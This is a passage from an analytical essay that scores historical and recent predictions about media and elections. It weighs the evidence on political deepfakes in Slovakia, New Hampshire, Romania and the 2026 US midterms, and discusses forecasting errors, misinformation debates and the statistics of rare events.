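Recorded Future's *Targets, Objectives, and Emerging Tactics of Political Deepfakes* (2024) identified 82 deepfakes of public figures in a year, almost the same number as Kapoor and Narayanan, but concluded that such fakes had had "tangible impacts" on elections. The similar counts suggest that the disagreement is mostly about how much harm each case did. Recorded Future sells security services, so it benefits from worry about deepfakes. An essay in Diálogo Político (2025) called the warnings "overblown or at least premature" because few people in most elections saw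 such content. The evidence on reach favors this view, at least for deceptive fakes.

### The prevention argument in 2024

Cost can't explain why the predicted flood of deepfakes didn't come in 2024, because by then a person with no special training could copy a politician's voice in minutes. This suggests that cost wasn't the main obstacle in 2020 either.

Daniel Schiff, who helped build the Purdue database, thinks detection tools, public awareness and outright bans all mattered. There is some direct evidence for this, which Meneses didn't have for 2020. Meta and OpenAI said their tools had blocked hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the American candidates. But many of those requests must have come from people who wanted a joke picture, and other tools were available. From August 2024, X's chatbot, Grok, generated images of the candidates with few restrictions, and no flood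 of deceptive fakes followed.

It isn't clear how much state laws helped. For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber ran detection software on websites, emails and X posts from a set of 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025. Candidates in states with laws on AI in elections did not produce measurably less AI content overall, though there was a modest difference in federal races. But most of these laws cover only "materially deceptive" material, while the software looked for any AI content, so a law could have deterred the worst fakes without changing the total.

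Safeguards probably stopped some fakes, but the explanation that fits both elections better is that people who wanted to deceive voters had easier ways to do it. After 2020, Paul Barrett of New York University told WIRED that the warnings may have worked by convincing would-be forgers that they would quickly be exposed. After 2024, he told PolitiFact that generative AI "turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters". Trump's false claim that Haitian immigrants were eating pets in Springfield, Ohio, spread because a presidential candidate repeated it, and the AI images came afterwards.

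### Slovakia

The Slovak parliamentary election of September 30, 2023 is the case people cite most often as an election swung by a deepfake. Two days before the vote, during a legal ban on campaigning, an audio recording began to spread. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk with a journalist about buying votes. Both said the conversation was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation, so AI's involvement is fairly well established. Šimečka's party then lost to Smer, the party of Robert Fico, who was friendlier to Russia.

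Smer won by about five percentage points, 22.9% to 18.0%. If a fifth of voters heard the recording, it could have produced that margin only if a net 12.5% of them switched from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, since

2 × 0.20 × 12.5 = 5 points

Only about a fifth of the listeners would have supported Progressive Slovakia to begin with, so roughly three in five of those supporters would have had to defect directly to its main opponent, which is hard to believe. Nobody measured how many people heard the recording, but if every voter had, the figure would fall to about one supporter in eight, which is still a lot but easier to believe.

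The polls that had shown Progressive Slovakia ahead lent support to the idea that the recording changed the result, but they may have underestimated Smer. Exit polls on election night did underestimate Smer, since they also put Progressive Slovakia ahead. The recording can't explain that error, because people answered the exit polls after voting, when any effect of the recording had already happened.

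*Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024) argues that crediting Fico's victory to a deepfake leaves out the conditions that made Slovak voters especially receptive to pro-Russian disinformation. Those conditions existed before the recording and would have helped Fico without it. Finishing first also didn't settle who would govern. Fico became prime minister because Hlas, the third-placed party, joined him, and it might have done so even if he had finished a narrow second. The verdict on the outcome must be "cannot be checked", but a decisive effect is unlikely.

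### New Hampshire

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a phone call in which an AI-generated imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. According to PolitiFact, a New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1, on behalf of the political consultant Steve Kramer.

The call didn't change the result. Biden wasn't on the ballot, but he won with about 64% of the vote because supporters wrote in his name. The call may have kept some people at home, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

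The robocall's main effect was on policy. Within weeks, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls, and it later fined Kramer $6 million. A jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025. Kramer said he had arranged the call to draw attention to the dangers of AI. If so, the best-known American deepfake of 2024 was meant as a warning, which makes it poor evidence of what people trying to win elections would do.

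### Romania

Romania is the only one of these countries where a court overturned the result. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had trailed far behind in most polls, came first in the opening round of the presidential election on November 24, 2024, with about 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on December 6, two days before the runoff. Declassified intelligence files described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had promoted him in a coordinated way, and a supporter who had paid TikTok users about $381,000. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending.

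The court's ruling mentioned the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, but the published evidence was about coordinated accounts, hidden payments and TikTok's recommendations. No deepfake played a central part. The forecasters of 2023 weren't warning about recommendation algorithms. If a scorer counts any such algorithm as AI, then AI was deeply involved, but it would also be responsible for most of what people have seen on social media since about 2010.

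It is also uncertain how many votes the TikTok campaign won. Romanians were angry about prices and corruption, and the investigative site Snoop reported that the governing National Liberal Party had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu. The intelligence files suggested Russian involvement but did not publicly prove it. Romania counts as a "happened" for a forecast that online manipulation would disrupt an election, since a court cancelled one because of it, but it is very weak evidence for a forecast about deepfakes or generative AI.

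### What a count of deceptive fakes misses

Generative AI was much more common in politics than one would guess from counts of deceptive fakes. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which roughly 12% of the images in ordinary users' X posts about the 2024 US presidential election were AI-generated. In their own data, detectable AI content from campaigns rose significantly between 2023 and 2025, candidates often didn't disclose it, and challengers used more of it than incumbents. Detection software makes mistakes, particularly with short texts, so the upward trend is more reliable than any single figure.

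For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Madeleine Daepp and colleagues interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan about how people were using AI. In India, they interviewed people in similar roles, as well as political consultants, influencers and advertisers who made content with AI. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade people rather than deceive them. They often made the use of AI obvious, which lowered their legal risk and protected their reputations. AI also helped propagandists translate messages and turn text into video. In Taiwan, the people trying to counter propaganda worried less about any single fake than about campaigns that made a view seem more popular than it was.

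Daepp and colleagues sort uses of AI by whether they are hidden or obvious, and by whether they promote or attack someone. Forecasters concentrated on hidden attacks. A flattering cartoon of a candidate is obvious promotion, and so is a video in which a dead party leader openly "returns" to endorse a successor. The interviews don't measure effects on voters, and India and Taiwan may be unusual, but they show that a low count of deceptive fakes is weak evidence that AI played a small part in a campaign.

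Politicians can also dismiss real evidence as AI-generated. In 2020, CNET's experts thought the mere existence of deepfakes was the bigger threat, and Chesney and Citron had expected something similar. In 2024, Trump falsely claimed that a crowd of Harris supporters was AI-generated. Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI after CNN reported offensive comments he had made on a pornographic forum. Robinson lost by about 15 points, though the excuse may have persuaded some of his supporters. These cases confirm that politicians would try the tactic, but they don't show that it works.

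### The 2026 midterms

By the US midterms of November 2026, AI had become an ordinary campaign tool. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found less than $50,000 in spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. Its early report on the midterms, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, identified only 33 AI ads, 20 of which had first run since the start of April. By early October the total was almost 170 ads and $80 million, according to *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) counted 220 ads and $137 million through October 11. The final figure was the $187 million that Deck reported, with Republican groups behind most of the ads.

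Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, explains that these figures are probably too low because AI use is hard to detect and many states don't require a label. But the figures don't measure deception, since they include any ad made even partly with AI, and sometimes AI only replaced stock footage of something like a handshake. They also measure spending on the ads, presumably mostly for airtime, rather than spending on AI itself.

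Some ads were the kind of attack people had warned about. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton ran an ad in which an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave an invented speech about God and gender. The Republican Party's Senate committee had already released a deepfake of Talarico reading his old social media posts aloud. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) notes that the words "AI Generated" were tiny and in a corner of the picture. Talarico had written the posts but had never recorded himself reading them, so it isn't obvious how to classify the video under Kapoor and Narayanan's categories.

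The share of AI ads carrying a disclaimer fell from 48% in the early Wesleyan report to 27% by mid-October. Less than two weeks before the vote, Dale Leal (2026) pointed out in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that there was still no federal rule on such ads.

Democrats won the election, and Talarico, one of the country's most deepfaked candidates, won in Texas. Javaid concluded that the ads hadn't swayed voters. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reached a similar conclusion, but quoted experts who thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and less trust.

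These are informed judgements, not causal estimates, because nobody randomly assigned the ads. The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterms since the Second World War, so Republicans would probably have lost seats whatever ads they ran.

The claim that the ads swayed nobody is also unlikely to be literally true. An earlier estimate for television ads was about six net votes per $1,000. At that rate, $187 million of conventional ads would have gained Republicans about 1.1 million votes, or roughly 1% of a midterm electorate. This is only a rough guide, because the rate comes from other elections and probably falls as spending rises. Still, it suggests that AI ads should be compared with conventional ads that cost the same. AI ads could have worked less well because voters disliked them. In a survey of likely voters that Greenwood cites, 95% said it was unacceptable for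 a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. But people also say they dislike negative ads, which campaigns keep running.

The midterms also provide some evidence on Meneses's prevention argument. A Senate candidate and a national party committee openly released deepfakes of an opponent, and most AI ads carried no disclaimer. If precautions had been the main thing protecting elections from deepfakes, 2026 should have gone badly, but observers saw no decisive effect. They could not have detected an effect of half a point in a few districts, so the midterms are evidence only against the claim that precautions explain the absence of large effects.

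Two new forecasts have already followed, neither with a number or a date. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Fortune that some voters may decide to believe nothing at all. Javaid (2026), in *Postmortem of AI ads*, reported that data collected by AI companies during this campaign would help target future ads at "hyper-specific audiences". Cambridge Analytica was selling something close to this ten years earlier.

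### Scoring the predictions

The experts at the University of Virginia described a use of deepfakes and its result, so their warning is scored in the table as if they had expected both. People who forecast that campaigns would use AI widely were right, but if they meant 2024, they were about two years early. Nobody has shown that a deepfake decided a national election.

| Claim | Horizon | Verdict by link | Strength of evidence |
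|---|---|---|---|
| A deepfake disrupts an election campaign and gets more than 2 million views before anyone debunks it (Crootof, June 2018) | End of 2018 | Capability: happened. Use and reach: did not happen. | Strong, except that nobody could count a fake that was never exposed |
| Deepfakes are not widespread in disinformation campaigns around the 2020 US election (Nisos, 2019) | November 2020 | Use: happened, since deepfakes stayed rare as predicted. The forecast covers no other link. | Moderate; platforms may have blocked some fakes |
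| A "tsunami" of misinformation, driven by AI, hits the 2024 US election (Etzioni, December 2023) | November 2024 | Capability: happened. Use: partly happened. Reach: did not happen for deceptive fakes. Effect on people and effect on the outcome: not part of the forecast. | Moderate; private messages are hard to count |
| Misinformation is the most severe global risk over two years (World Economic Forum, January 2024) | January 2026 | Cannot be checked, since the ranking has no common scale of harm. | No agreed measure |
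| Operatives put deepfakes in attack ads and turn an election at the last minute (University of Virginia experts, August 2023, read as a forecast) | Not stated; scored to November 2026 | Capability, use and reach: happened by 2026. Effect on people: cannot be checked. Effect on the outcome: cannot be checked, and no case is established. | Strong for use; weak for both effects, which rest on informed judgement |
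| Politicians dismiss real evidence as AI-made, and the public trusts less as a result (CNET's experts, 2020, one reading) | Not stated; scored to November 2026 | Capability and use: happened. Reach: partly happened. Effect on people and effect on the outcome: cannot be checked. | Strong for use; weak for the rest |

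## Errors that recur across the predictions

Twenty-seven claims about media from radio to generative AI now have verdicts. The verdicts suggest that forecasters were fairly good at predicting what a medium could do and how people would use it, but poor at predicting its effect on voters and elections. The size of that gap depends a good deal on which claims are included.

The table below covers 26 of the claims. It omits the World Economic Forum's ranking of global risks, which has no verdicts on separate links. "Yes" means the link happened, "no" means it didn't, a question mark means it can't be checked, and a dash means the claim has no verdict on that link. Where turnout and choice of candidate had different verdicts, the table uses the one for choice of candidate. The second column is based on what would be good or bad for democracy, so Goebbels's ambition counts as a fear. An asterisk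 marks ten claims that, by a rough judgement, were made while it was still in doubt whether people would use the medium in the way described.

| Claim | Hope or fear | Capability | Use | Reach | Effect on people | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio ends the demagogue (1920s) | Hope | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Radio links voters and politicians (before 1927) | Hope | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
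| Political radio sways the masses (Jarres, 1924)* | Fear | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Radio indoctrinates beyond escape (Goebbels, 1933) | Fear | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | ? |
| Television exposes insincerity (Taft, 1951) | Hope | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| Television broadens participation (Mickelson, 1960) | Hope | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A computer predicts a speech's effect (Greenfield and Pool, before the 1960 election) | Neither | No | Yes | ? | ? | ? |
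| Television sells candidates (McGinniss, 1969) | Fear | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| Entertainment disengages citizens (Postman, 1985, narrow) | Fear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Television hollows out debate (Postman, 1985, broad) | Fear | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| Most votes move online (2004 survey)* | Hope | No | Partly | No | ? | No |
| Civic involvement rises (2004 survey) | Hope | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
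| Groups of zealots grow (2004 survey) | Fear | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | Partly |
| Most people filter out opposing views (2004 survey)* | Fear | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | ? |
| Social media lowers trust and helps populists (2010s) | Fear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Cambridge Analytica decides a presidential election (2016) | Fear | ? | Partly | ? | ? | ? |
| Cambridge Analytica wins the Brexit vote (popular claim) | Fear | – | No | No | No | No |
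| Russian tweets decide the 2016 election (popular claim) | Fear | No | Yes | Partly | ? | No |
| Online ads have large effects on votes (Dorsey, 2019) | Fear | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| A deepfake disrupts a campaign in 2018 (Crootof, 2018)* | Fear | Yes | No | No | – | – |
| A deepfake tips some election (Chesney and Citron, broad)* | Fear | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Not yet due |
| A deepfake tips the 2020 election (Chesney and Citron, narrow)* | Fear | Yes | No | No | No | No |
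| Deepfakes stay rare in 2020 (Nisos, 2019)* | Neither | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Politicians dismiss real evidence as fake and trust falls (CNET's experts, 2020)* | Fear | Yes | Yes | Partly | ? | ? |
| Last-minute deepfake ads turn an election (University of Virginia experts, 2023)* | Fear | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| An AI "tsunami" hits the 2024 election (Etzioni, 2023)* | Fear | Yes | Partly | No | – | – |

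### Reading the table by link

| Link | Happened | Partly happened | Did not happen | Cannot be checked | No verdict or not yet due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 14 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Use | 19 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach | 13 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Effect on people | 0 | 7 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| Effect on the outcome | 0 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 4 |

None of the 26 claims was rated a full "happened" for either kind of effect. Albright's check of the 1967 forecasts fits this pattern, since the computing forecasts that did so well in it were about machines.

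Some of the gap is built into the scoring, because a medium can hardly change people it never reaches. A fairer test uses only the 17 claims where the predicted reach happened at least partly. For nine of these, the predicted effect on people can be checked. Six of those effects happened only partly, and three did not happen. The forecasters' accuracy therefore fell most between predicting that a medium would reach people and predicting how it would change them. They usually had the direction of change right but expected too much of it.

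The figures for use also overstate the foresight behind the predictions. Mickelson gets a "yes" for use and reach, but most American households already had a television when he wrote, so predicting this took no foresight. Of the ten claims with an asterisk, the predicted use happened fully in five and partly in three.

Even if every effect on people marked with a question mark as uncheckable had happened, the success rate for effects would be 11 out of 23, or 48%, still well below the 73% for use. Among the claims with an asterisk, though, the same assumption gives three out of seven for effects and five out of ten for use, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

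Adding claims could also change the result. If someone had predicted in 1996 that a partisan cable channel would shift some votes, the table would include a prediction with a "yes" on every link. Only the four claims from the 2004 survey come from a list that researchers drew up in advance. Most of the others are included because people remembered or quoted them. Two statements appear twice under different readings, and no second coder has checked the verdicts. The pattern is decent evidence about well-known predictions but much weaker evidence about forecasters in general.

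### Expecting too much

In predicting a "tsunami," Etzioni assumed that messages that are easy to produce would also reach many people. A tool that writes a thousand times as many messages doesn't give anyone more time to read them. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, in their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cite a study of 2 million WhatsApp messages in India. Of the 1,858 that went viral, fewer than two dozen contained AI-generated content.

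Big audience figures can make a small share of attention look large. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that Facebook's 20 most viewed American posts in early 2023 had 776 million views, only 0.04% of the total. The Russian posts that may have reached 126 million Americans made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

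The same error recurred just before the 2026 midterms. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reported that AI-driven disinformation was "flooding voters' feeds", but its main figures were the number of AI-made ads and the money behind them. Those ads reached people because somebody bought the airtime. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 stories, but still needed real news outlets to reach readers.

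Goebbels assumed a passive audience, but in some German towns propaganda reduced support for persecution. Voters already have party loyalties, and they usually adjust their views only slightly when they hear something new. Even a message they believe may not change their vote. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute paper, fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs but have a negligible effect on how people intend to vote. People also choose much of what they see. In one study that Budak and colleagues cite, 41% of views of far-right YouTube videos came from links on other sites.

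The University of Virginia experts pictured one decisive event, a deepfake in the last days of a campaign. This is easy to imagine, but it requires a close race, a fake that spreads widely, and enough people who change their votes because of it. If each of these had a one in five chance and they were independent, all three would occur together in one of every 125 elections on average. Releasing a fake late gives opponents little time to expose it, but also leaves little time for the fake to spread.

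A recurring error is to consider how one side uses a new medium and overlook its opponents' use of it. McGinniss described Nixon's advertising team at length, but Humphrey was advertising too. If one side's ads win it 2 points and the other side's ads win back 1.8, the election moves by only 0.2 points. Radio had a clearer effect in Germany, where whoever ran the government could keep opponents off the air. Forecasts about chatbots will also have to account for how opponents respond. Xinhua describes groups on the American left and right that already study what chatbots tell voters about candidates, and the group on the left also recommends ways to change it.

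Jarres wanted the state to control radio because he worried about what others might broadcast, so he overlooked politicians as a source of harm. Fakes from strangers still get more attention than falsehoods from politicians, although politicians can reach a mass audience much more easily. Budak and colleagues cite an estimate that fake news websites made up 0.1% of Americans' media consumption when television was included. After India's 2024 election, the media entrepreneur Ritu Kapur said the country hadn't needed AI for misinformation because it had "plenty coming from politicians."

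Whether forecasts are hopeful or gloomy seems to depend on the public mood. All six hopes in the table, including the prediction that civic involvement would rise, date from 2004 or earlier. Every later claim is a fear, except the one from Nisos. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, argues that utopian and dystopian forecasts both assume a technology affects everybody in the same way. Forecasters who assume this can easily switch from one to the other while still expecting an enormous effect.

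The fears were more accurate than the hopes. Of the claims with a checkable effect on the outcome, four of seven fears partly came true, compared with one of five hopes. The sample is tiny, and the table leaves out some later optimism, such as Jared Cohen's praise of Facebook in 2011. But these results don't support the idea that forecasters go wrong mainly by being too gloomy.

### Missing the effect, or looking in the wrong place

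Forecasters also missed a real effect. Nobody in the table predicted that television would lower turnout in midterm elections, which is one of the best-supported effects in the whole record. Turnout fell by about 0.2 percentage points a year. Two years after a county's first broadcast, the loss would have been about 0.4 points, and turnout often changes by more than that for other reasons. After 20 years at the same rate, the loss would be about four points.

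It was also easy to overlook how television did harm, because forecasters focused on what it would tell people, and much of the damage came from people giving up things like newspapers and radio news to watch it. In Italy, many of the people most affected by entertainment television were under ten at the time, so a forecast that looked only as far as the next election could not have captured the effect on them.

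Orben observes that people who doubt a panic routinely hear that the real effects will take longer to appear, and treats this as one reason panics are hard to refute. But that reply would have been correct about television and turnout. Simon and Altay leave room for something similar with AI, because they think the evidence from 2024 rules out strong effects on elections but not subtler ones.

The predictions also neglect weak democracies. None of the 26 claims is specifically about a country outside Western Europe and North America, and research on misinformation has the same bias. Budak and colleagues expect false and extremist content to be more common elsewhere, partly because platforms make less effort there. In 2020 Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding and dealing with false or misleading content, but only 13% of that time went to content from outside the United States. In 2021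 it offered its services in 110 languages but had reviewers for only 70.

Germany in 1933 is a warning about what a new medium can do when courts and opposition newspapers can't resist the people who control it. It doesn't show that voters in poorer or less democratic countries are easier to fool, and Simon and Altay call that assumption paternalistic. They add that a government that has already fixed an election hardly needs its propaganda to work, and that internet blackouts and violence are bigger threats there. A new medium may therefore matter most in countries where elections are still competitive but institutions are fragile. Romania's annulled election fits that description only loosely, and nobody has tested the idea properly.

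The most important omission from the predictions is probably partisan ownership. People make predictions when a medium is new, but an owner with a political aim can arrive decades later. Fox News started about 40 years after television had reached nearly every American county, and Berlusconi also used existing technology. By then, the major debates about what television would do to democracy were largely over.

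A network is also more powerful than an ad campaign because it keeps pushing in one direction between elections, and opponents can't copy it in a few weeks. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute paper, commentators after the 2024 US election seemed to worry more about figures such as Elon Musk, who owns X, and the broadcasters Tucker Carlson and Joe Rogan than about AI-made content. AI companies have political interests of their own, and Xinhua reports that they spent millions of dollars lobbying against unfavorable laws before the midterms. But the AI forecasts in the table cover only what outsiders might do with the tools, not what the companies might do with them.

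### Why the errors persist

One explanation is that people think others are easier to influence than they are themselves. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983). He added that people sometimes respond to a message only because they expect it to sway others. A legislator who has never fallen for a deepfake may still want to ban deepfakes to protect other people.

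The blog post *The Third Person Effect* recounts one of Davison's examples. In 1945, nearly four in five respondents to American surveys said that the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their own attitude toward Jews in the United States, but more than half expected other people's attitudes to change, for better or worse. Davison ended by asking whether we overestimate the effect on others or underestimate the effect on ourselves, which we can't determine from the gap between the two answers.

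Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, surveyed 300 people in Britain and 302 in the United States to find out who worries most about misinformation. They tested five possible explanations, including dislike of new technology and a belief that the world is dangerous. The most reliable predictor was the third-person effect, the belief that other people are more easily influenced than oneself, with correlations of 0.28 in Britain and 0.30 in the United States. Worry was associated with a low opinion of strangers, but not significantly with doubts about friends and family. In a second pair of surveys, people who were more worried were also more willing to like and share alarmist headlines.

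A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the differences in worry between people, so other factors must explain most of them. The participants were volunteers on a survey website, and nobody asked them to forecast anything. Across the surveys, 77% thought people in general were more vulnerable to misinformation than they were. Some of them were surely right, given that the median participant in the first survey had a bachelor's degree, so vanity may not fully explain the result.

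Orben describes a four-stage cycle that involves institutions as well as individuals. In the first stage, a panic forms because people see technology as an uncontrollable force that changes society, and they connect the new medium with their existing worries. In the second, politicians win attention by confronting the medium, as Senator Estes Kefauver did with comic books in 1954, and leave scientists to find the answers.

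In the third stage, the scientists start almost from scratch because they have no shared theory. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Researchers have since asked about addiction to video games and social media in much the same way. They usually begin by asking whether a medium harms everyone, and only later ask who is harmed and by what content. In the fourth stage, useful evidence arrives too late, a newer technology takes over, and the old worry fades unresolved.

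Orben was writing about children's well-being, and the cycle fits elections only in part. The first two stages match the alarm about deepfakes well, but the third matches less well because researchers on elections do build on earlier work. Wang, for example, could compare the persuasion rate for Father Coughlin's broadcasts with the rate for Fox News. In the fourth stage, a new technology restarts the cycle, but warnings about the same technology, deepfakes, returned in 2020, 2024 and 2026. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalled that 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election", then applied the warning to the midterms.

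Simon and Altay, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, attribute the alarm about AI mostly to incentives. Technology companies, like Cambridge Analytica before them, benefit when people think their products are powerful, even dangerously so. Computer scientists get most of the attention in debates about AI's effect on society, though society is not their specialty. Bold claims bring academics and journalists an audience, which can lead to funding for academics. Politicians want to be seen acting, and a frightening technology can distract from harder problems or strengthen an existing case for regulation.

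The last two motives on their list are more respectable. It makes sense to act before a technology becomes too entrenched to change, and people in fragile democracies have often seen digital tools do real harm. The paper doesn't measure how much any of these motives matters. Sceptics have incentives too, since platforms like low estimates of harm and debunking a popular fear can attract attention. Simon and Altay were sceptical before 2024, and Altay co-wrote the surveys on the third-person effect, so these two explanations are less independent than they look.

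### Does a panic mean a false alarm?

The history of panics explains why people raise the alarm, but it can't show that a particular alarm is false. Suppose one new medium in five does serious harm to elections. If people panic about every new medium, the panic carries no information, and the chance of serious harm is still 20%. If they panic about all the harmful media and 80% of the harmless ones, a panic raises the chance slightly, to

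0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.24

or 24%. In neither case does a panic make harm less likely. Calling something a panic is a reason to look for better evidence, and the five links are one way to organize it.

A fear can also have been justified even though people stopped talking about it, and lists of past panics make it easy to assume otherwise. Television did keep people from voting, for example, though hardly anyone worries about that now.

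False alarms can do harm, though. Walker (2026) reported in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts feared voters would start to doubt real footage as well as fall for fakes. Altay and Acerbi cite research in which alarming stories about deepfakes made people more sceptical of videos in general, including genuine ones. Warnings may therefore add to the doubt that Walker's experts feared. Even so, Simon and Altay (2025) accept in *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections* that overreacting to AI may do less harm in the long run than underreacting.

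### The dispute over misinformation

Some researchers think the sceptics have gone too far. Scientific American describes a vigorous academic debate about how big the problem is, and cites a commentary in *Nature* that called online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. Budak and colleagues had argued in the same journal that exposure to false or extreme content is low and concentrated among a small group of people who seek it out. Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. One study found a much lower share on a different measure, with untrustworthy sites accounting for 5.9% of visits to news sites around the 2016 election.

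In *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) reject what they call the "minimizing position". They argue that misinformation is common enough to matter if it is defined reasonably broadly, and that it affects important beliefs and behavior.

How serious a problem misinformation is depends heavily on how it is defined. The Pulitzer Center describes research by Jennifer Allen and colleagues on vaccine stories that circulated on Facebook in early 2021. Some of the most widely read came from reputable outlets but had misleading headlines. Each did less to put people off vaccines than some outright fake news did, but together they had a much larger effect because far more people saw them. If such stories count as misinformation, Ecker and colleagues are right that it is a substantial problem. But much of the blame then shifts from anonymous fakers to the established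 press, which Budak and colleagues also hold responsible for spreading falsehoods.

The two sides also tend to have different effects in mind. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, finds that misinformation typically has very large effects on beliefs and considerably smaller ones on attitudes. Ecker and colleagues can therefore be right about beliefs while Budak and colleagues are right that nobody has shown social media to be the main cause of polarisation. Any effect on votes is more indirect still. *Thinking clearly about misinformation* calls the choice between treating misinformation as a cause and treating it as a symptom a false dichotomy. Someone who already distrusts the government may look for false stories about it and trust it even less after reading them.

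Ecker and colleagues seem most persuasive when they warn against dismissing a small average effect. Budak and colleagues largely agree, since they want platforms to measure exposure among extremists, where they think the risk is greatest. In the second half of 2020, 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for about 80% of exposure to extremist channels. A group that small could turn violent without changing the average vote. Of the claims in the table, only the 2004 prediction about zealots comes close to describing this danger.

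Better data would help settle the argument, but they are getting harder to obtain. According to *Misinformed about misinformation*, some American academic institutions closed after lawsuits over misinformation research, and platforms have been ending data-sharing arrangements with researchers.

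## When a low score is misleading

Seven of the 26 claims were wrong about the effect on the outcome, though some of the people who made them may still have been reasonable. A sensible warning about an unlikely event will usually turn out wrong, and a warning that people act on may turn out wrong because they acted. But forecasters who were simply wrong can use the same excuses, so each excuse needs a test that it could fail.

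### Rare events

If each of 60 independent elections has a 10% chance of being decided by a fake, the chance that fakes decide none of them is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. If all 60 pass without a decisive fake, 10% was almost certainly too high. But if the chance for each election is only 1%, the chance of that result is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. A forecaster who said 1% should have thought it more likely than not that fakes would decide none of the 60 elections, so that result doesn't count against the warning.

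Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation hasn't yet harmed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends a rule that a Canadian statistician named Hanley published in 1983. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, we can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from finding the probability *p* at which a run of *n* cases without the event would be only 5% likely:

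(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 60 elections the upper bound is 5%. That rules out a forecast of 10% but not one of 4%.

The bound is too low if the elections resemble one another. In 2024, campaigns in many countries had the same AI tools and used the same platforms, so whatever made fakes ineffective in one country probably did so in others. Vets have a formula for this, since cows in one herd tend to catch the same diseases. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the "design effect" as

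*D* = 1 + (*b* − 1) × *ρ*

where *b* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* measures how alike they are, with 0 meaning no more alike than cases from different groups and 1 meaning identical. If the 60 elections fall into 12 groups of five and *ρ* is 0.5, *D* is 3. The 60 elections then provide roughly as much information as 20 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 14%.

Undetected cases raise the bound further. In a review of statistical methods for cattle diseases, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain how a country can show that its herds are free of an infection when nobody can test every animal perfectly. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely testing was to find the infection if it was present. Similarly, if observers would recognize only half of all decisive fakes, the bound doubles from 14% to about 28%. The share they would recognize may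 be lower than half, because a fake that moved the vote by half a point would be very hard to identify.

These corrections greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose the chance that a fake decides any given election is either 1% or 10%. With 60 independent elections and perfect detection, finding no decisive fakes is about 300 times as likely if the chance is 1% as if it is 10%. With the equivalent of 20 independent elections and half of decisive fakes missed, finding none is only about 2.5 times as likely at 1% as at 10%.

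Landslides should also be excluded from the count, since no plausible fake could have decided them. If only 15 of the 60 elections were close, the upper bound for close elections is about 18%, even assuming that those elections were independent and nobody missed a case.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that treating an upper bound as a best guess can lead to bad decisions. They recommend being "candid" by stating what you believed beforehand and then updating it. Someone who knew of one decisive smear in 100 earlier elections, and then saw none in 60 more, could estimate the chance at 1 in 160, or 0.6%.

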